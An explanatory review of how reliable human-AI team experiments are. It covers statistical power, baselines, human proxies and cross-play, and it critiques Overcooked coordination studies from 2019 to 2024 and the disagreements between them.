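# How reliable are human-subject studies of human-AI team performance?

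## What a human-AI team experiment measures, and how it can mislead

In a human-AI team experiment, people do a task with an AI system while researchers measure how well the pair performs. The task may be a cooperative video game, a programming job, a medical diagnosis, a laboratory procedure or a judgement about which of two AI answers is correct. Researchers usually compare the pair to similar people working without AI, but sometimes to the AI alone or to people working with a different AI.

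The reliability of these experiments matters in practice because developers and regulators use the results, which can come from a few dozen volunteers in a laboratory, to judge whether a model is safe to release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "human uplift studies" among its examples of ways to test a model. An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that measures how access to AI changes what people can do. Developers who sign the Code promise to release a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. They must also set their criteria for "acceptable" beforehand, as explained by CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

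### Better than whom?

Suppose, as an invented example, that people answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and get 70% right. An AI system gets 80% right on the same questions, and people who see the AI's answer before giving their own get 76% right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the 6-point gain over unaided people human augmentation. It uses human-AI synergy for a pair that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. There is no synergy here, because the pair scores 4 points below the AI.

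If the human and the AI make their mistakes independently, the 76% team score means that the people in the example chose between their own answer and the AI's barely better than a coin toss would. Under that assumption, both are right on 56% of the questions (0.7 × 0.8), both are wrong on 6%, and they disagree on the other 38%. A person who kept every shared answer and tossed a coin over each disagreement would score 75%. Always siding with the AI would score 80%, and judging perfectly when to trust it would score 94%.

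A human-AI pair can score higher or lower than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who outperform the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it.

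Which baseline matters depends on the claim. If the worry is that a chatbot might help an untrained person make a weapon, the right comparison is the unaided human, because augmentation is itself the danger. Augmentation may also be all that matters where the law requires a human to decide. But testing the claim that a human reviewer improves an AI system's decisions requires the AI-alone score, which most experiments don't collect. The October 2026 update of the review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) had an AI-alone baseline for only 171 of 1,955 measured effects. The remaining experiments could detect augmentation but could not show whether there was synergy.

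### Changing the partner

In research on cooperative games, the AI is a fellow player, and the pair earns one joint score. S(agent, partner) is the average score an agent earns with a given partner. The game, its rules and the agent stay fixed, and only the partner changes.

| Name | Written | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | S(A, A) | A copy of the agent |
| Cross-play score | S(A, B) | An AI agent that A did not train with |
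| Proxy score | S(A, P) | A human proxy, meaning a program that stands in for a person |
| Score with people | S(A, H) | A real person |

Self-play overstates how well an agent works with other partners, because agents that train together settle on conventions that other partners may not share. Consider a game in which two players meet in a corridor and score a point if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. One training run may produce an agent A that always keeps left, and another may produce an agent B that always keeps right. Each agent always scores with its own copy, so S(A, A) = S(B, B) = 1, but A and B collide every time they are paired, so S(A, B) = 0.

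*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to measure how much agents rely on arbitrary habits from training. Researchers train one algorithm several times from different random starting points, pair each resulting agent with itself and with every other, and enter the scores in a square grid. The mean of the diagonal is the average self-play score, and the mean of the other cells is the average cross-play score. A large gap between the two means that the agents rely heavily on such habits.

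Cross-play began as "a cheap proxy" for a training method's potential with human players, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) described it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Their goal was zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner without joint practice. But in cross-play, agents A and B come from the same algorithm, so they are still similar. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) treats cross-play alone as too weak a test and adds 40 partners from four other training methods.

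None of those partners is human. A human proxy is meant to be closer to one, and is usually made by recording people playing and training a model to imitate their moves. Models trained only by imitation tend to be fragile. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) made proxies for the cooperative card game Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, and the imitation-only version scored zero in 70.92% of three-player games with copies of itself. The figure was 0.27% after further training by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), regularised to limit how far it changed the imitated play. This makes the proxy usable, but it also means the proxy is partly a product of the same kind of training as the agents it is supposed to test. Only a trial with people can settle whether S(A, P) predicts S(A, H).

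### Who takes part, and in what order

In a between-participant design, each person works either with AI or without it, and should be assigned at random. In a within-participant design, each person does both. The within-participant design needs far fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, so differences in skill cancel out.

But when the same people work both with and without the AI, the order can affect their scores. Suppose that everybody in the invented example first answered questions alone (70%) and then answered new ones with the AI (76%). If practice raises scores by 4 points, the AI contributed only 2. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which half of the people start with the AI. That half would score 72% with the AI and then 74% alone. Averaged over both orders, the scores are 74% with the AI and 72% without it, which gives the true gain of 2 points.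 Counterbalancing fails when working with the AI affects later performance differently from working alone. For example, an hour with the AI may teach people its methods, or it may give them less practice than they would have had alone.

Practice is one source of a learning effect, a change in performance over a study as people get used to the task, the tool or the partner. Randomising people between groups keeps this effect from favouring one group by accident, but the result still describes people at whatever stage of learning the study caught, usually the very beginning. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that the typical study had a single session, no practice trials, a median of 30 trials and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only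 ten of the 74 had any condition with such feedback, and only three of those ten examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The rest reported an average, which can be 73% whether people stayed at 73% throughout or improved from 61% to 85%.

Berger and colleagues suspect that this habit makes human-AI pairs look worse than they need to. They compared studies that also differ in many other ways, and none of those studies varied feedback experimentally, so the suspicion is reasonable but untested.

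Results can also depend on whether participants are novices, with no training in the task, or experts, who have done it for years. If the invented participants were replaced with specialists who score 90% alone, the AI, at 80%, would be the weaker member, and the same advice that helped the first group could lower the specialists' scores. Skill at the task is also separate from skill with the tool, so a programmer with twenty years' experience may be a beginner with an AI assistant. The reviews disagree on how much the choice of participants matters. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. In 2026, with newer studies of generative AI, they found that crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants.

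### How many people

To plan the size of a study, researchers first express the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The effect size d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, and Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples. If individual scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 6-point gain is d = 0.5.

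Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. By convention researchers aim for 80% power and test at the 5% level, which means that they accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect where there is none. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for comparing two groups, which under those conventions becomes

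n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.5, the rule gives 16/0.25 = 64 people per group. Because d is squared, halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed, so d = 0.25 requires 256 per group. The rule also gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size can reliably detect. With 20 people per group, this is d = √(16/20), or about 0.9, which is a very large effect. In the invented example, it would be a gain of nearly 11 points.

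Some researchers plan this way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a target of 130 people per group to detect d = 0.35, as the rule prescribes. Many studies are much smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 count of user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in which the median study had 20 participants in total and three quarters had 46 or fewer. Some safety studies are also small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with sample sizes that include 8, 10, 57 and 100 people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial on biological weapons with groups of 8 to 10. With 10 people per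 group, the rule gives a detectable effect of almost 1.3 standard deviations.

A within-participant design, in which each person is tested in both conditions, can detect the same effect with fewer people. If a person's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, a study needs 34 people to detect d = 0.5, compared with 128 split between two groups. *Bloom* (2025), a study of behaviour-change support that uses a language model, had 54 participants. That gave it enough power to detect changes within a person of 0.39 standard deviations or more, but differences between its two conditions only if they were at least 0.78.

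A small study that finds no effect is hard to interpret when assessing safety. With 20 people per group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) extends about 0.62 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A trial that observed no difference would therefore still be compatible with an uplift of 0.6. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that estimating an effect to within 0.2 takes about 193 people per group.

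Not everybody accepts that uplift studies should aim for high statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for these studies, and that they should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. One of its reasons is that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single unambiguous answer. Detailed description is surely the better way to learn why a tool helps, and observing ten people closely can reveal a failure that no average would show. The premise about regulation is weaker. Under the Code, a developer must decide whether to proceed with a release, and a developer who cites a study as a reason to proceed is using it to answer a yes-or-no question, whatever its designers intended.

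### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.3 and many teams each test it with 20 people per group. Their estimates will vary around 0.3 with a standard error of about √(2/20) = 0.32. An estimate must exceed 1.96 × 0.32, or about 0.62, to count as a significant benefit, so every significant benefit will be at least twice the true effect. About one team in six will find one, and their estimates will average close to 0.8. In the units of the invented example, a real gain of under 4 points would be reported, on average, as a gain of more than 9.

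The average over all the teams would be about right, but the picture is distorted when readers look only at the significant results, as they do when journals and headlines favour them. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured this distortion by simulating studies of a true effect of 0.5. At 80% power, the significant estimates averaged 1.13 times the true difference. This rose to 2.12 times at 20% power and 2.86 times at 10% power, where about one significant result in eighteen pointed in the wrong direction. Statisticians call the exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error and the wrong direction a type S (sign) error.

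When a large study repeats a small study that found a striking effect, readers should expect a smaller effect, even if the first team did everything properly. Naqvi and colleagues advise people planning studies to treat published effect sizes as upper bounds.

### Many games, few people

Studies of games and of short decisions often report hundreds or thousands of trials, which makes them look large. But games by one person resemble each other, because a strong player tends to do well in all of them. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures the resemblance: it is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between people. When each person plays m games in a single condition, the number of games overstates the information in the data by a factor known as the design effect:

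design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 20 people each play 30 games, and the correlation between games by the same person (ρ) is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 600 games carry as much information as about 88 independent games (600/6.8). An analyst who treats all 600 as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of √6.8, or about 2.6, which makes chance differences more likely to look like real effects. Having the same people play more games adds little, because each person can contribute at most the equivalent of 1/ρ = 5 independent games, or 100 across all 20 people. Recruiting more people raises that limit.

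The same problem applies to trained agents. A grid of eight agents has 56 cross-play cells, but still only eight agents. Wolski and colleagues came across a set of eight in which three were noticeably weak, and those three appear in 36 of the 56 cells. To keep their confidence intervals valid, they counted each agent in only one pairing within a set. Likewise, if all the people in a study play with one trained agent, the result applies to that agent and is only weak evidence about the method that produced it.

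### From a result to a claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) groups the ways an AI trial can go wrong under four types of validity, taken from a standard work on experimental design by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. Construct validity is whether the score measures the ability the claim is about. Lines of code per hour, for instance, would be an inadequate measure of programming skill. Internal validity is whether the AI caused the difference, which is harder to establish if people in the control group secretly use a chatbot. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, tasks and versions of the AI. Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data support the stated effect, and it is weakened by low statistical power or by counting each game as a separate participant.

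The labels vary between documents. The Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and its glossary includes sample size and statistical power under internal validity. It does not list construct validity, although a precise, well-controlled measurement of the wrong thing does not help anyone decide whether to release a model.

Reproducing a result means repeating the same analysis on the same data, which catches errors in code and arithmetic. Replicating it means asking the same question with new data, here from new people, and only replication can show that the first result came from an unusual sample. A finding can pass one test and fail the other. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that about half of published claims replicate, and that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original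 result. The Code's definition of reproducibility refers to consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions. Under a literal reading, a developer could satisfy it by rerunning the analysis on the stored data, without testing any new participants.

Human-AI team experiments are also harder to replicate than most psychology experiments. By the time other researchers repeat a study, the developer may have replaced the model, and participants may have had another year of using AI at work. If the second result differs from the first, the first may have been a fluke, or it may have been true for the earlier model and less experienced users.

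## Overcooked: agents that play well with themselves and badly with people

Studies of cooperative games are easier to repeat than most human-AI experiments, because the AI partner is a small program that other researchers can retrain years later. Many use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version to test whether agents that coordinate well with copies of themselves also coordinate well with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used the game to study coordination with unfamiliar partners.

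Two players, each controlling a chef, share a kitchen drawn on a grid. On every time step a chef moves one square, waits, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. The players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 steps, transfer it to a dish and carry the dish to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. There are five standard layouts:

- Cramped Room is so small that the chefs easily bump into each other.
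- In Asymmetric Advantages, one chef has a short path from the onions to the pots and the other has a short path from the pots to the serving counter, so it pays to divide the work.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop on which the chefs block each other if they go opposite ways.
- In Forced Coordination, one chef can reach only the onions and dishes, and the other only the pots and the serving counter.
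- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter, and passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only benefit from a human's mistake, whereas in a cooperative game the mistake hurts both players. In their example, an agent chooses a move that would earn the pair 8 points if both played perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and the pair gets 1 point.

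### The 2019 experiment

Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each layout. The self-play agent practised only with copies of itself. Another agent came from population-based training, in which three agents practised with each other and altered copies of the best replaced the worst.

The human-trained agent practised with a model of human play. To build the model, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of online workers playing together, then discarded incomplete games and games that scored less than one person could have managed alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout. They randomly split each layout's games in half and trained an imitation model on each half. They used one model as the practice partner and reserved the other as the human proxy, which the human-trained agent would not play with until the test. They also trained a reference agent with the proxy itself, to show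 what score was attainable.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored far lower with the proxy than with themselves. They struggled even to match the score of an imitation model playing in their place. The human-trained agent scored much higher and came closer to the reference agent's score.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. Each person played with one type of agent in all five layouts, for 400 time steps per game. The human-trained agent outscored the other two in three layouts and roughly equalled the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between agent types with variation within each type, showed that scores differed significantly by agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the human-trained agent outscored both the self-play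 agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

### Why the effect was weaker with people

Carroll and colleagues report in their abstract that real people showed the same pattern as the simulation, "though less strongly". They guess that people adapted to the agents, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even when a person stood in the way. People worked this out and kept clear. The proxy reproduces habits from old recordings and doesn't learn during a game, so it would keep colliding with such a partner. Adaptation would help the self-play agent most, because the human-trained agent already fits in with its partner.

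This guess is based on observations of people playing, which Carroll and colleagues call speculative. If it is right, scores should have risen as people got used to an agent, but they did not report whether this happened.

There are also two more mundane explanations for the difference between the simulation and human results. First, the human-trained agent's practice partner and the proxy came from the same pool of recordings and the same learning method. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the practice partner was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person, which would exaggerate the agent's advantage in simulation. Second, the simulation and the human study used different agents. After both were finished, Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and reran only the simulation. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the agents, and the experiment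 cannot show how much.

### How strong is the human result?

Sixty people playing five layouts each should produce 300 games, but Carroll and colleagues inspected the games by hand and excluded 41 from the main analysis: 15 with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-trained agent. They removed games that ended early or in which the person did nothing. They also removed games in which the person made no real attempt to cook and mainly watched the AI or got in its way. They suspected that these participants, who knew their partner was an AI, were testing its limits.

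An appendix reports the analysis with these games put back. The human-trained agent still beat the population-trained agent (p < .01), but the comparison with self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). The appendix gives the overall result as F(2,250) = 4.10, p < .01, but the correct p-value for that F statistic is about .018.

Excluding people who refuse to play is reasonable if the question is how well an agent works with people who are trying, and the removals were spread fairly evenly across the agents. But the researchers chose to exclude them after seeing the games. An inflexible partner might also make a person give up on cooking, in which case the exclusions would remove part of the effect under study. The number of removals is also unclear. The residual degrees of freedom, 224 and 250, are roughly the number of games minus the few quantities the analysis estimates. They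 imply about 232 games in the main analysis and 258 in the full one, a difference of 26, but the appendix lists 41 removals.

A more serious problem is that the analysis treated about four games by the same person as if four different people had played them. It adjusted for layout and for "player index", which apparently means which of the two chefs the person controlled, but it had no term for the individual participant. A separate term for each of the 60 people would have left at most 236 degrees of freedom from 300 games, and the full analysis has 250. Because each person met only one type of agent, a comparison based on people would have 57 degrees of freedom instead of 224.

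Dividing F by the design effect from the previous section shows roughly how much this matters. Treating all games as independent gives p = .002 for the main result. If games by the same person correlate at 0.2, p rises to about .02, and at 0.5 it rises to about .08. The paper does not report this correlation.

With about 20 people per agent type, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so its estimate of the human-trained agent's advantage is probably too high. Everyone also played the layouts in the same order, so differences between layouts can't be separated from the effects of practice.

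The human study is only suggestive on its own, but later studies support its result. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) found the same ordering with new participants, and in a 2025 study described below, self-play agents trained on a single layout again did worse with people than agents with broader training. The finding that such agents make poor partners for people holds up, but how poor they are is much less certain, and the simulated results don't predict it well.

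### How proxies mislead

Imitation models in Overcooked tend to get stuck. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, report that 58% of the actions in the human recordings are "do nothing". They suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react. A model that imitates these recordings stands still most of the time. Carroll and colleagues made the model take a random action whenever it had stayed in one place for three steps. A later team kept that rule and removed "do nothing" from the model's choices. Each fix produces a different partner, so scores "with a human proxy" can refer to different proxies in different papers.

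The game itself also varies. Mahlau and colleagues report that in the release current in January 2024, players could start cooking before all the ingredients were in the pot, producing a soup worth nothing. Earlier releases did not allow this mistake and were much easier to play well. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* used its own version with tomato soup, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added two layouts with new ingredients and orders. Mahlau and colleagues say it is often difficult to tell which version other researchers used. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the layouts have the same names.

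An agent can also come to depend on the details of the proxy it trained with. Carroll and colleagues tested this, in effect, with a planning program that searches for the best sequence of moves given a prediction of what its partner will do. The planner did well with the proxy when it used that exact proxy to predict its partner's moves. When it used the other imitation model, built from the other half of the same recordings, the pair often got stuck in loops and delivered little or nothing. Both programs always chose their most likely action, which made loops harder to escape. Still, if swapping one imitation model for a very similar one can hurt performance this much, a good score with a proxy is weak evidence of how an agent will do with real people, who differ from the proxy far more.

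Even so, some of the game's record results come only from tests with simulated human partners. Mahlau and colleagues report that their agent, Albatross, beat the previous best by 37.6%, but its partner in that test was a model trained to imitate human players. The improvement may well carry over to people, but we can't tell from this test.

Proxies can still be useful for ranking agents. Zhang and colleagues tested their new agent and several rivals with an imitation model and with 73 people, and the new agent came first in both tests. A proxy may be good enough to identify the best agent in a group but still give an inaccurate estimate of its lead.

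### Was the problem a lack of human data?

Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents need to learn about people, but they noted that practising with an imitation model might help for another reason. The model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so it exposes the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this explanation unlikely because population-based training should also make agents more robust, and it hadn't helped. However, their population had only three agents, which is not much variety. As a better test, they proposed training a single agent on arbitrary layouts to see whether self-play became more viable.

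*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that independently trained agents can fail with each other. They may have settled on incompatible conventions, such as opposite directions around a loop, or small differences in timing or movement may lead one of them into a situation it never met in training. Gessler and colleagues call the second problem poor state coverage and illustrate it with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button turns on an odd-numbered or an even-numbered light depending on the animal, so the other player can always work out the answer. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because they had only seen the lights turned on by the buttons their training partner favoured.

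To measure how much state coverage matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents per layout in the ordinary way, then ten more that began their practice games from varied positions. They collected these positions by pairing the agents with each other and saving every tenth state of the games. Each agent still practised only with itself. The table gives average scores.

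| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 140 | 44 |

Varied starting positions more than doubled the cross-play score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked come largely from poor state coverage. That fits most of the table, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remain in the two layouts built around a loop, where incompatible conventions seem most likely. The method also gave the agents some familiarity with their test partners, because the saved positions came from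 games with those same partners.

None of these partners was human, so the results may not show how well the agents play with people. In the table's first row, self-play agents in Cramped Room had almost no trouble with each other, yet in the 2019 study the human-trained agent beat the self-play agent there when the partners were people. The two studies trained their agents differently, so the comparison is loose. But Gessler and colleagues also report that if a person playing with the agents from Carroll's public demonstration in that room leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. The human-trained agents did this too. This looks like poor state coverage that cross-play misses, since a trained agent would rarely scatter plates around the kitchen.

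### Self-play in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran essentially the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed, and included people. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained agents on them in self-play, leaving out the five standard layouts. They recruited 80 people, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit, and each person played short games with every type of agent in random order. Each game used a newly sampled agent from a different training run, so the results are evidence about the training method as well as about one agent that happened to train well or badly.

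The agents trained in many kitchens scored higher with people than self-play agents trained on the test layout. They also beat agents from fictitious co-play (p < .001), a method that trains an agent with a population of self-play partners at different stages of learning. The many-kitchen agents were not trained on the test layouts or on any human data.

E3T agents, which had trained on the test layout, scored highest with people. E3T is a self-play method in which the partner acts partly at random during training and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. When the partners were other AI agents, the many-kitchen agents scored higher than E3T, so cross-play scores did not predict which would score higher with people. Despite the many-kitchen agents' lower scores with people, participants rated them as better partners and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest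 that these agents get out of people's way even when this lowers the score.

E3T's success also counts against the idea that agents need human data. Its random partner doesn't resemble any person, but it forces the agent to cope with unusual situations. Carroll and colleagues thought their imitation model might be providing the same benefit by accident.

But agents trained in many kitchens still have conventions. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2025 study, examined several agents trained this way and found that their habits differed. In one position in Counter Circuit, for example, some preferred to walk left with an onion while others turned to the pot. The team then trained a new agent with a range of such partners, again across many kitchens. It scored significantly higher with the 73 people than the agent trained in many kitchens by self-play alone did. The new agent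 also learned to predict the next state of the game, so partner variety may not fully explain the higher score.

Conventions matter even more in tasks with many equally good solutions. In a task from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents must each reach a different goal, and there are 24 ways to divide the four goals among them. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

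The most likely cause of the 2019 result is that self-play on one layout exposes an agent to too narrow a range of situations and partner habits. This explanation is better supported than the claim that agents specifically need data from people, because several methods without any human data improved on single-layout self-play with real partners. Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues showed that varied training can recover some of the lost performance, but neither group included an agent trained on human data, so their studies don't establish whether human recordings would add more.

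## Overcooked: does training on human data help?

If an agent mainly needs varied practice, training with enough different artificial partners should prepare it to play with people as well as training on human recordings does. A DeepMind team tested this in 2021. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* reports that an agent trained without human data outscored one trained on human data when both played with real people. Three years later, researchers at the University of Washington made a similar comparison and got the opposite result.

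### Ninety-six partners against one

The DeepMind method, fictitious co-play, has two stages. First, the team trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting points, so each could settle on its own conventions. The team kept three versions of each agent: one untrained, one partly trained that earned about half of the final score, and one fully trained. This produced a pool of 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. In the second stage, a new agent practised with partners drawn at random from the pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

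The co-play agent did much better when its training pool included less skilled partners. With a human proxy, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained experts. The experts-only version also did much worse with people (p < .001).

The DeepMind team trained the human-data agent with an imitation model, as in 2019. They recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four per layout, with the agents in random order. With human partners, the co-play agent delivered more soups than the human-data agent and agents trained by self-play or in a population that practised together (p < .001 for each). The human-data agent beat the self-play agents (p < .001), as it had in 2019.

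This analysis was sounder than the 2019 one because it included a term for each participant. The degrees of freedom confirm that these terms were included. Of the 2,280 games, 1,824 involved the four agents in the main comparison, and subtracting 114 for the participants and 3 for the differences between agents leaves the reported 1,707. The co-play agent's lead over the human-data agent (t = 7.8) was about half a standard deviation of single-game scores. Some people may have benefited from the co-play agent much more than others, which the analysis did not allow for. But even if the benefit varied between people with a standard deviation as large as the average lead, t would still be about 6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the lead.

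It is less clear whether the DeepMind team gave human data a fair test, because they had only about a third as much of it as the 2019 study. They recorded five games between people on each layout and used half of this data to build the practice partner. The 2019 study had 12 to 17 games per layout, also split in half. The DeepMind team reports the difference as 12,000 steps of data per layout against 18,000, which understates the gap. Five games of 1,200 steps contain only 6,000 steps, so the 12,000 figure apparently counts each player's moves separately, whereas 18,000 matches about 15 games counted once.

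The team found that its imitation models performed about as well as the 2019 ones overall, though worse in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. But a model can play competently and still represent very few people, and two and a half games can involve five or six players at most. The experiment compared 96 varied partners with one imitation of a handful of people. It established that variety beats a small amount of human data, but it didn't test a larger amount.

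### The opposite result in 2024

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recruited 80 people on Prolific to play with nine types of agent. The study used Counter Circuit and a harder version in which players could make onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient could ruin a dish. The table shows average scores with people for six of the agents.

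| Agent | Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Harder layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | Self-play agents at three stages of training | 26 | 34 |
| CoMeDi | Agents trained to have incompatible conventions | 57 | 27 |
| MEP | Agents rewarded for varied behaviour | 76 | 64 |
| Human-data agent | A model imitating people | 54 | 85 |
| MEP + GAMMA | New partners generated from MEP agents' games | 81 | 88 |
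| GAMMA-HA | As above, adjusted towards human play | 91 | 93 |

The human-data agent scored at least twice as much as the co-play agent on both layouts, including Counter Circuit, where the DeepMind team had found its co-play agent at least as good as any other. On the harder layout, the human-data agent also beat MEP and CoMeDi. Liang and colleagues noted that this contradicted published results.

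In GAMMA, the researchers' own method, a model compresses each recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style, and learns to turn such numbers back into actions. Choosing new numbers produces new partners. For GAMMA-HA, the researchers also trained the model on some human games and chose numbers close to the average human style.

The last two rows of the table test the value of human data better than the comparison between rival methods does, because the agents are otherwise similar. Adding human recordings raised the score from 81 to 91 on Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 on the harder layout. But MEP + GAMMA, which used no human recordings, did about as well as the human-data agent on the harder layout. This suggests that human data is one way to get useful variety, and that it adds only a little once an agent already has plenty.

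Even that small gain is uncertain, because the paper's statistics look too precise. The paper reports p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹³ for the comparison between GAMMA-HA and fictitious co-play on Counter Circuit. If each of the 80 people had played one game with each agent, the reported averages and standard errors would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷. The analysis seems to have treated far more than 80 scores per agent as independent, so the standard errors are probably too small. If they should be three times as large, the 27-point gap between the human-data and co-play agents on Counter Circuit would still be more than five standard errors, but the 10-point gain from adding human data would be less than one standard error.

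The paper also overstates its own agent's lead. The text says GAMMA-HA surpassed the most competitive baselines by 60% and 43%. In the paper's results table, however, the best baselines were MEP on Counter Circuit and the human-data agent on the harder layout, so GAMMA-HA's leads were 20% and 9%. The 9% lead was not statistically significant (p = .43).

### Why the two studies disagree

The obvious explanation is that the human-data agent may have done better in 2024 because it had more human data. For Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues used the public recordings from 2019, which contain 15 games of about 1,200 steps, or roughly 18,000 steps in total. For the harder layout, they recorded 38 games of about 400 steps, or roughly 15,000 in total. They set some of this data aside for testing. The DeepMind practice partner learned from the equivalent of 3,000 steps per layout. But the amount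 of data can't explain why the 2024 agent compared best with its rivals on the harder layout, where it had slightly less data.

The co-play agents also differed. Liang and colleagues built their pool from 8 self-play agents instead of 32. When the DeepMind team tested pool size with a human proxy, going from 32 agents to 8 reduced deliveries from 10.6 to 9.1, a 14% loss that is too small to account for the reversal. Training time may matter more. The DeepMind agents trained for a billion steps, whereas the 2024 co-play agent trained for 100 million and the human-data agent for 150 million. The two teams used different learning algorithms, so their step counts are not directly comparable, but within the 2024 study the human-data agent trained for 50% more steps than the co-play agent.

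The harder layout probably favours human data for another reason. CoMeDi's training method selects agents that cooperate badly with each other, while penalising behaviour that would sabotage a game. Mixing an onion strategy with a tomato strategy can leave the pot in a state that no player can fix, so the training pool did not include both kinds of agent. As a result, the CoMeDi agent never learned to use tomatoes and scored 27. A partner modelled on human play can introduce strategies that an artificial population lacks. If that is the main benefit, human data should help most in tasks with many possible strategies, which would include most real work. However, one new kitchen is weak evidence for this, and MEP + GAMMA handled it without human data.

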